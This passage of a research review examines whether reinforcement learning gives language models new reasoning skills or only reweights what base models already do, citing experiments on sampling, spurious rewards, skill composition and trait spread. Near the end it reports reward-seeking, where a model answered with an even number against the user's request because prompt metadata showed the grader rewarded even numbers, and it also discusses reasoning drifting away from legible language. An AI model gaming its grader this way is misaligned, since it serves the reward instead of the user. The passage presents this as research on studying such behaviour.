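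Comparisons at individual token positions avoid this problem. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that RL mainly re-ranks tokens that the base model already considered plausible. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) found that at the 10% of positions where the base and RL models' predictions differed most, 89% to 99% of the RL model's preferred tokens were among the base model's top three.

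In an exception, two models were most likely to open AIME solutions with the word "Answer" after RL on instruction following, though their starting models had given it average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. So RL can make a rare step dominant, although a step with a probability of 0.4% is still easy to find in a thousand samples.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much these few choices matter. They generated text with Qwen3-4B-Base, but inserted the token from a GRPO-trained version of the model wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. The table shows accuracy on 120 AIME problems.

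| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| RL model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90% of the gain. With 256 attempts, this mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone. Most of RL's improvement therefore doesn't depend on the narrowing that came with it.

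These experiments support the claim that RL adds few new steps, but they don't settle whether it adds new skills. Responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the 4% that were borrowed came to roughly 250 tokens per response. Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, but this didn't reproduce the benefit. The RL model had learned which of several plausible steps to take in a given context, and whether that counts as a new skill depends on how "skill" is defined.

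### Better sampling without training

If RL only concentrates a base model on its best solutions, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same job. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales the results:

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

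Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to six solutions with probability 0.1 each. At $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by $0.4^2$ and $0.6^2$, which gives the second a probability of 69%. The power distribution weights them by $0.4^2$ and $6 \times 0.1^2$, which gives the first a probability of 73%. The power distribution therefore favours an opening that leads to one very likely solution over an opening that leads to many unlikely ones.

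Nobody can compute this distribution directly, because rescaling would require the probability of every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their method picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how likely each version is. The method uses no training or answer checking, but it nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, beat it on programming problems, and produced more varied responses. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

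The result doesn't hold on harder problems or with some other models. Zhang and colleagues applied the same sampler to three base models and compared it with RL:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Always the top token | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
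| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling recovered only a small part of the gain on MATH-500, and on AIME it did no better than always choosing the top token. The sampler may partly explain this, since the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) approximated the power distribution more accurately and still found that power sampling beat low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task. This could explain Karan and Du's original success, because two of their three models were from the Qwen2.5 family, including one specialised in mathematics.

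The reply refutes the claim that RL only makes likely responses more likely, but not the broader claim that RL reweights responses, because a reward can also favour unlikely ones. If only route C is correct in the geometry example, power sampling at $\alpha = 4$ lowers its probability from 5% to about one in 39,000, while RL raises it because it uses the reward.

### Random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several kinds of reward in *Spurious Rewards*. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

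| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

A random reward can't teach mathematics, so the ability behind that gain must come from the base model. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its responses before training and over 90% afterwards. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. If those two rates had stayed the same, writing code in every response would have raised accuracy by 11.5 points, so the increase in code writing explains at most about half of the gain. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random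 rewards to clipping, which can amplify behaviours that are already likely.

The gains from random rewards mostly did not appear in Llama and OLMo models. They also shrank on AIME 2025, an exam written after every model's training data cutoff, where uninformative rewards all changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Qwen's training data may have included the older test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

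*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards but not with random or wrong ones. With correct rewards, the model also surpassed its best-of-16 score from before training. Chen and colleagues, who also found gains from random rewards, reply that their training problems don't appear among Qwen's listed sources, but this doesn't answer the concern that Qwen had seen the test problems.

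But memorised problems can't be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to pretraining and midtraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. Shortly after midtraining began, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of the eight runs reached 59% or more. The effect was unstable, and random rewards added more than 10 points on average at only three of twelve midtraining checkpoints.

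Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Training with random rewards still raised a midtraining checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction alone seems to have elicited useful behaviour that training could then strengthen by chance.

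Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to how papers of this kind measure gains. They argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. If such a prompt gives the same improvement, RL added less than reported, but the result also supports the idea that the base model already had the ability.

Spurious rewards work mainly on Qwen models, so they don't support a general argument that RL only reweights what the base model can do. They show that some published RL gains involve no learning from the reward, but they don't show this for gains from correct rewards, which were much larger in OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining. Even that large gain is compatible with reweighting, because a model that succeeds 2.5% of the time already produces correct solutions.

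### Small changes to the weights

RL can produce large gains with very small changes to a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters. On harder tests, including AIME, they kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousand times fewer parameters. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

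Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase. Knowledge of arithmetic won't fit in that space, so it must already be in the pretrained weights. But a short prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and a small update could too. It could make the model check its work at every step and so solve problems that it almost never solved before. Morris and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the knowledge comes from pretraining, but not about which problems the base model could solve within a given budget.

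In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found useful changes to a model's weights without RL or any other step-by-step training. Their method, RandOpt, makes thousands of copies of a model and adds different small random numbers to the weights of each. It tests every copy on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to new problems by vote. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.8% to 87.1% on GSM8K. Random changes were more often useful in larger pretrained models, and RandOpt achieved almost nothing on models without pretraining.

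The comparison favours RandOpt, because 50 altered models vote on each question, while the standard PPO and GRPO results use one answer. When Gan and Isola let the other methods vote too, the accuracy of those methods on Countdown puzzles rose to about 79%. A single altered model did much worse than the 50 together.

Gan and Isola also broke down the gain on GSM8K under a strict grader. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from problems where the original model had the right number in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems where its answer was wrong. The 12.3 points are a real improvement, but Gan and Isola compared the vote with one answer from the original model, which might have solved many of those problems with more attempts. They leave open whether such random changes can produce dramatically new skills, and note that the gains level off with larger models and more random guesses.

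## When does RL produce something the base model could not?

RL can turn a model that almost never solves a kind of problem into one that usually does. The best evidence comes from artificial tasks where the model already knows the steps of a solution but rarely puts them together. Evidence that RL can teach a strategy unrelated to anything in earlier training is much weaker. In these studies, "could not" means the starting model did not solve a problem in a set number of attempts, often 128 or 1,024.

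### Long training

The controlled run by Yue and colleagues, which supports the reweighting view, lasted 450 steps. ProRL tests whether RL adds more when training runs much longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model eventually outweighs the reward. ProRL avoids this by periodically resetting the reference model.

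*Scaling Up RL*, a report from the same NVIDIA team, describes a run of this kind. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs, or about 16,000 GPU hours. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001. The team trained in eight stages and reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first stage without a reset, programming scores dropped sharply.

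Average scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in code and 55 on logic puzzles. But part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model kept putting answers in a box instead of the required tags, so it scored poorly even on simple algebra and arithmetic. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the team attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

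*ProRL* makes a stronger claim, that long training solves some problems the starting model fails on however many responses it samples. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces this evidence to two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Wu and colleagues also saw ProRL keep its lead on three kinds of puzzle, which supports the claim. However, a model could score near zero at every $k$ because it uses the wrong answer tags on almost every attempt, rather than because its reasoning fails.

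### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In their tasks, the model must work out the result of applying functions to a string. For example, if $f$ moves the first letter to the end and $g$ writes the string twice, then $g(f(\text{abc}))$ is "bcabca". The model first learned the individual functions by next-token prediction, then was trained with RL on problems that nest two of them.

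RL also improved performance on deeper nestings that never appeared in training. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% with three nested functions, and reached about 15% with four. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this improvement, and RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations.

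Other studies mostly agree that the training problems themselves must require combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained models on each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

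The effect extends to ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that the answer to one supplied a number needed in the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after RL on joined pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 80% and 70% respectively. These models could already solve many of the chains, so the result shows that the skill transfers to longer chains but does not show that RL created it.

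How well a model learns to solve a problem through RL depends on how the problem's parts fit together as well as how many there are. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied RL on Countdown puzzles. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build expressions with new structures. They learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on expressions nested to the right, such as 20 − (3 × (7 − 5)).

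Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where RL did not teach composition. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with relabelled numbers, then ran RL on chains of three to five subproblems. RL helped a lot if the SFT data had included chains of two, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each subproblem.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with the string experiments. Starting difficulty may explain the conflict, because Yuan and colleagues began RL with two functions, not three to five parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. When RL was applied directly to string problems with four nested functions, accuracy stayed below 3%. After SFT on compositions, accuracy was about 40%, and RL raised it to about 50% with half as many training tokens as the direct run.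 *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the 24 string functions of Yuan and colleagues, likewise credits the combination of SFT on worked compositions and RL.

### Starting from zero reward

If no rollout succeeds, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues got past this problem with DELTA, a set of artificial programming tasks. One group of tasks comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a new programming language for it, so no model could have seen a solution during pretraining. A typical task is to accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

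Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test problems of this type in 128 attempts at each. Plain GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Suppose two of eight programs pass half the tests and the other six pass a fifth. An all-or-nothing reward gives all eight an advantage of zero because none is correct. Partial credit gives the two better programs an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same values the all-or-nothing reward would give if only those two were correct.

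Partial credit alone also stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. This makes sense because a program can pass many tests with the wrong approach. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes every test where acceptance is correct. But when Sun and colleagues continued training from this checkpoint with the all-or-nothing reward, fewer than 1% of programs were correct for about 450 steps, and then success rose abruptly. The final model solved nearly every test problem. They saw similar jumps with other models and tasks.

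The number of samples helps explain the long plateau. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct program would appear about once every 13 steps. Over 450 steps, the model wrote about 346,000 programs, compared with 12,800 in the test of the starting model. The starting model might have found a few solutions with as many attempts. Plain GRPO still failed to build on any such successes, while the staged method led to near-perfect performance.

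### Building shortcuts from single steps

Ordinary pretraining data is too large for anyone to be certain whether it contained a particular strategy. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer on an artificial language with 20 letters, where a letter can expand into certain strings and each of those strings can contract back into the letter. They pretrained the model on random chains of single expansions and contractions.

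In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to its original letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the final letter and the output format. On harder problems, applying one contraction at a time exceeded the token limit, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step.

Before RL, the model solved 10 of the 16 easiest test problems within 1,024 attempts, but none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After RL, it solved problems from both of those groups within 16 attempts. During training, the model first got better at single contractions. Valid shortcuts started to become common around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. The model also reused the shortcuts it had found.

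Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection finetuning (RFT), which keeps the model's successful rollouts and trains on them by next-token prediction. RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off. It found some valid shortcuts, but also produced many more invalid ones than RL did. Their explanation is that GRPO learns from failures too. Suppose $n$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, and a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO then pushes the step up or down in proportion to

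$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose an invalid step appears in one of two successes and four of six failures. GRPO makes the step less likely because it appears in a smaller share of successes (50%) than failures (67%). RFT makes the step more likely because it discards the failures and trains on the success that contains it.

The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data. When contractions often followed one another there, the model discovered shortcuts earlier in RL and used more of them. A model that had seen contractions equally often, but less often in a row, did not develop shortcuts in the same way. RL could join steps into a procedure only if the pretraining data already contained such steps in sequence.

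The 256-token limit makes this result less general, because with more tokens the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time. The experiment is strong evidence that RL can build a shorter procedure, but weaker evidence that RL reaches answers the pretrained model couldn't reach with a longer one.

In a similar experiment, Qwen3-4B had to simplify logic circuits within a token limit. SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time, and it then solved 39 of 40 circuits that this method could finish within the limit. On four groups of 40 harder circuits, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in those groups within 16 attempts, using at least one valid shortcut each time. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that neither SFT nor RL had required, so it hadn't just memorised rewarded strings.

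### Varying pretraining and RL together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied the amounts of pretraining and RL in models that play chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, finetuned them on written-out lines of play, then ran RL on puzzles with a single best move at each turn. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the share of puzzles solved on one attempt followed

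$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts moves in human games), $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, $C$ is the computation used for RL, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. A tenfold increase in RL computation adds $g(N,T)$ to the score, and this gain was larger for models with more pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. The formula describes runs that are still improving, so it can't show where the score would level off.

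When total compute was small, using most of it for pretraining worked best. As total compute for the 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. But in larger models, RL hardly changed the fraction of puzzles solved within 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining often raised that fraction more than RL did, as the reweighting view would predict.

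RL's effect on individual moves was more mixed. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. It also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why the 16-attempt score barely improved.

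If the base model makes a move with a probability of 4%, the move appears at least once in 16 samples 48% of the time. Raising that probability is reweighting by most definitions, not discovery. Discovery is a better term when a puzzle needs several such moves in a row, because the base model is very unlikely to sample the whole sequence by chance.

The results from chess and the artificial language both suggest that RL needs a capable starting model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for finetuning in general. In its controlled experiments, finetuning all of a model's weights added missing retrieval and reasoning skills only when the finetuning lasted about as long as pretraining. Even models with 8 billion parameters needed a trillion tokens of pretraining before they began to do the simplest kind of two-step reasoning without writing out the steps.

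### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

If RL makes a model invent new behaviour, its written reasoning might also become less like ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that this happens on tasks the base model can't be led to solve with behaviour it already has. They measure drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts:

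$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

RLVR provably sets no upper limit on drift, because a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads. SFT does set a limit, because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of texts. These theorems establish how far a model can drift under each method, but not how far it usually does.

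Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K with RLVR and with SFT, using five random seeds for each. Before finetuning, the models went on to write and answer new questions after answering the original one. The grader counted only the last answer, so a model could score much higher just by learning to stop. To measure drift, three other models tried to predict the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. A negative number in the last column of the table means the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT.

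| Model | First answer correct, before training | Last answer correct, before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could get about two thirds of its gain from RLVR by stopping after its first answer, and its reasoning stayed as readable as after SFT. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. The difference remained when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models trained with different seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning after RLVR than after SFT, so each run seems to have changed the reasoning in a different way.

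This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three models and one dataset. GSM8K is also only loosely "novel" for Llama, which already got some answers right and would probably have solved many of the problems given hundreds of attempts. Qwen may not have drifted because of its pretraining or its starting accuracy, since it differs from the other two models in both.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that, whatever the cap on drift, raising it allows a higher maximum reward. This is because the best policy always gives the most likely correct answer, while human language leaves some probability for other answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer otherwise. A model that keeps the same reasoning text but makes the mistake 1% of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats. If it makes the mistake once in a million attempts, the drift is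 1.06 nats.

Drift in this sense therefore grows without limit as errors disappear, even if the reasoning text doesn't change, because Sullivan and Koller count it as drift when the same reasoning leads to different answers. But the theorem doesn't show that models must write unreadable reasoning to earn high rewards. It also doesn't establish how much a given cap would lower the reward, and the paper has no experiment on this. It does cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and performed worse when its developers penalised the mixing.

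### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Sullivan and Koller mention the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. They attribute recent progress of this kind mainly to larger-scale RLVR. Nobody could have supplied these solutions as training data, because no person had found them. But we can't tell from these results how much of the ability came from RL, because no published comparison gives the base models the same problems and number of samples. A fair test would also have to give both models the same tools, time per attempt and way of picking out correct proofs.

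### Where each side is right

The base model's starting success rate explains much of the disagreement. In a post about their string experiments, Yuan and colleagues argue that RL looks like mere reranking only when the base model already has a decent pass@k. On MATH500, for example, the base model in the controlled run by Yue and colleagues failed on only about 19 of the 500 problems within 256 attempts, which left RL few new problems to solve. New abilities are most likely to appear on tasks where the base model sometimes succeeds, but less often than on MATH500, or where SFT, partial credit or easier problems can raise its success rate above zero.

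New abilities may not appear in a short run. Anyone who stopped the Manufactoria run after 400 steps of all-or-nothing reward would have concluded that RL had failed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new reasoning patterns, but they trained for 500 to 1,000 steps with a KL coefficient 500 times the one in *Scaling Up RL*. More steps don't always help, though. Yue and colleagues' model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts as training went on.

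Long runs also need varied rollouts, but variety alone isn't enough. In *Scaling Up RL*, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 made early training unstable and lowered AIME scores, while 1.2 gave steady improvement. Reducing the lower clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.1 in the same study raised entropy, but the model learned less well. RFT also produced many shortcuts in the artificial language, most of them invalid.

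The best evidence that RL only reweights what the base model can already do comes from tasks that need an unfamiliar strategy. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings after RL. Models trained on DELTA's bouncing-ball simulations handled harder and combined versions of what they had practised, but still failed when the solution required a different idea, such as recognising that a path repeats exactly.

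Krishnamurthy and colleagues show how much can depend on which strategies a model has seen. Some of their arithmetic problems ask for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits undoing the operations from the end. They used SFT to train three copies of a model on different solutions, then tested them on problems with six to nine operations, longer than any in the SFT data.

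| Solutions in the SFT data | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

During RL, the model trained on both methods learned which one to use for each type of problem. This reweighting doubled its accuracy. RL on long problems also made it better at carrying out the methods. The model trained only to work forwards never learned to work backwards, and its accuracy on problems that asked for the starting number was 10.7% before RL and 11.0% afterwards.

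## Which behaviours become fixed, and which disappear?

RL makes a behaviour more common if it tends to appear in responses that score above average, whether or not it helped to earn the reward. A behaviour becomes fixed when nearly every response shows it, because training then has no alternative to compare it with. Behaviours disappear when they tend to appear in low-scoring responses, and sometimes by chance, when the policy samples an equally good alternative more often. What the model did before RL strongly affects which behaviours become fixed and which disappear. Traits that matter for safety seem to spread and persist in similar ways, but the evidence comes from few models, and one prominent result failed to replicate on another model.

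### Traits that rise without earning reward

In the geometry example, suppose the policy restates the question in 80% of responses that use route A and 20% of those that use B or C. Restating affects neither the answer nor the reward. But if only A is correct, and training raises A's share from 70% to 90%, the share of responses that restate the question rises from 62% to 74%.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking and compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes, which began in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

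They describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be a score for how strongly a response shows a trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The covariance is the selection term, which measures how far the update moved probability towards responses with the trait. In the example, $\omega$ is 1.29 for route A and 0.33 for the other two, and the covariance is 0.12, which equals the 12-point rise. The transmission term measures changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for anything researchers measure from the text alone, because a flattering response is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can matter for traits inside the network, because the model may come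 to represent them differently.

The equation is an identity, so it would hold for any update, and a close match with measurements doesn't confirm a theory of RL. It also needs the probabilities from after the update, so it can account for a change but can't forecast one. But it does show when selection can act. If a share $p$ of responses has a yes-or-no trait, the selection term equals

$$p(1-p)\,(\bar\omega_{\text{with}} - \bar\omega_{\text{without}}),$$

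where the two averages are over responses with and without the trait. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a trait in half of all responses and about 0.01 for one in a hundred, so the same difference in $\omega$ moves the rarer trait about 25 times more slowly. At 0% or 100%, selection can't move the trait at all.

The same equation describes changes in entropy if each response's score is its negative log-probability. The average score is then the sequence entropy, and for small updates the selection term becomes the covariance formula that Cui and colleagues tested. A single update can therefore lower entropy and spread a trait without either change causing the other.

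The selection term is one number, so it doesn't show which part of the training favoured a trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and tested it across RL pipelines. A developer who knew which pressure was spreading a misaligned trait could change the part of the training that creates that pressure, instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

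### When a shortcut takes over

Soubki and colleagues first tested hitchhiking on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Each action had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward, and some actions also had a trait that didn't affect reward. Under GRPO, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated.

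Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the model earned reward only for choosing the correct option. The suggestions were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After training, they gave the model wrong suggestions and measured how often it followed them.

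Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models trained with suggestions that were correct 10% or 25% of the time. At 50%, one of three runs ended up following nearly every wrong suggestion. At both 75% and 90%, two of three did. Models trained without suggestions answered 99% of the test questions correctly, so they could learn the arithmetic.

Copying a suggestion that is usually right earns reward, so training probably reinforced copying directly more than it carried it along with other rewarded behaviour. The run at 50% is harder to explain, since copying earned only about half the reward that doing the arithmetic could have earned. The model probably kept copying because its rollouts had lost variety. If all eight rollouts for a question copy the suggestion, they all succeed or all fail, and the group produces no gradient.

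RL finetuning can also change the features inside a model. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to follow 15 features through 20 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. Features that were more active in correct responses before training generally became stronger, while those more active in wrong responses became weaker. Most of the change came within about five steps, although accuracy kept rising after that. To rule out transmission, they trained only the layers above the one they measured. The experiment doesn't show whether any of these features helped the model answer correctly or merely accompanied correct answers.

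### What the model did before RL

Researchers often can't trace a winning behaviour to its source, because most developers don't publish their pretraining data. *Echo Chamber* (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining its own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on a general mathematics corpus mixed with question-and-answer datasets in various proportions. RL then amplified one way of answering from the pretraining mixture and collapsed the others. Some of what the models learned still carried over to other problems, since RL on GSM8K also improved their results on the harder MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on AIME.

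A model can improve a lot through such a shift even if it gets no better at any one reasoning pattern. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that the success rates of different patterns stay fairly stable during RL, while the share of responses that use each pattern changes. Suppose one pattern succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%. A policy that uses them equally often has an accuracy of 60%. If RL raises the better pattern's share to 90%, accuracy rises to 76%.

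RL doesn't always leave a model with only one strategy. The model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on both forward and backward methods kept both. This is compatible with *Echo Chamber* if a strategy survives when it works best on some recognisable type of problem. In the geometry example, route C could survive if the training set included a type of problem that only C solves. For preserving a rare method, the choice of RL prompts may therefore matter as much as any penalty or bonus.

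RL can also strengthen a useful habit only if the model already shows it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examined four such habits: checking one's work, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the desired result. How much a model used these habits at the start strongly affected whether it improved through RL. A small amount of finetuning on the habits before RL enabled large gains even in models that had lacked them.

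Priming is better evidence than a comparison between models, which may differ in many other ways. The paper calls the habits a causal factor in improvement. The result also fits the $p(1-p)$ factor. RL has few examples to reinforce when a habit appears in one response in a thousand, but light finetuning could make the habit common enough for RL to increase it further. Which habits grow probably depends on the task. For example, backtracking helps when a model can detect that an attempt is failing, but it may help less with creative writing.

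When the reward allows many kinds of answer, chance can decide which behaviour becomes fixed. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B on questions about itself and on moral dilemmas, and had the model score its own answers from 0 to 9. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with two versions of the request for a score. After 600 steps, the models behaved very differently. One spoke as a political party loyalist, one wrote hyphenated word salad, and another praised its own answer as deserving full marks. Before training, the model always denied having feelings or being conscious, but many of the trained models claimed one or the other. Some of these said yes to almost any question, so the claims are poor evidence that the models have feelings or are conscious.

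Zhong calls this a toy project, and the set-up makes the runs more likely to diverge, because each change in the model can also change how it scores the next answer. But the arithmetic runs with suggestions also split between two outcomes, even though they used a fixed reward, which should hold runs closer together.

### Does RL teach models to please the grader?

A model trained on reward might learn to pursue whatever it thinks its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking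 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also describes this example.

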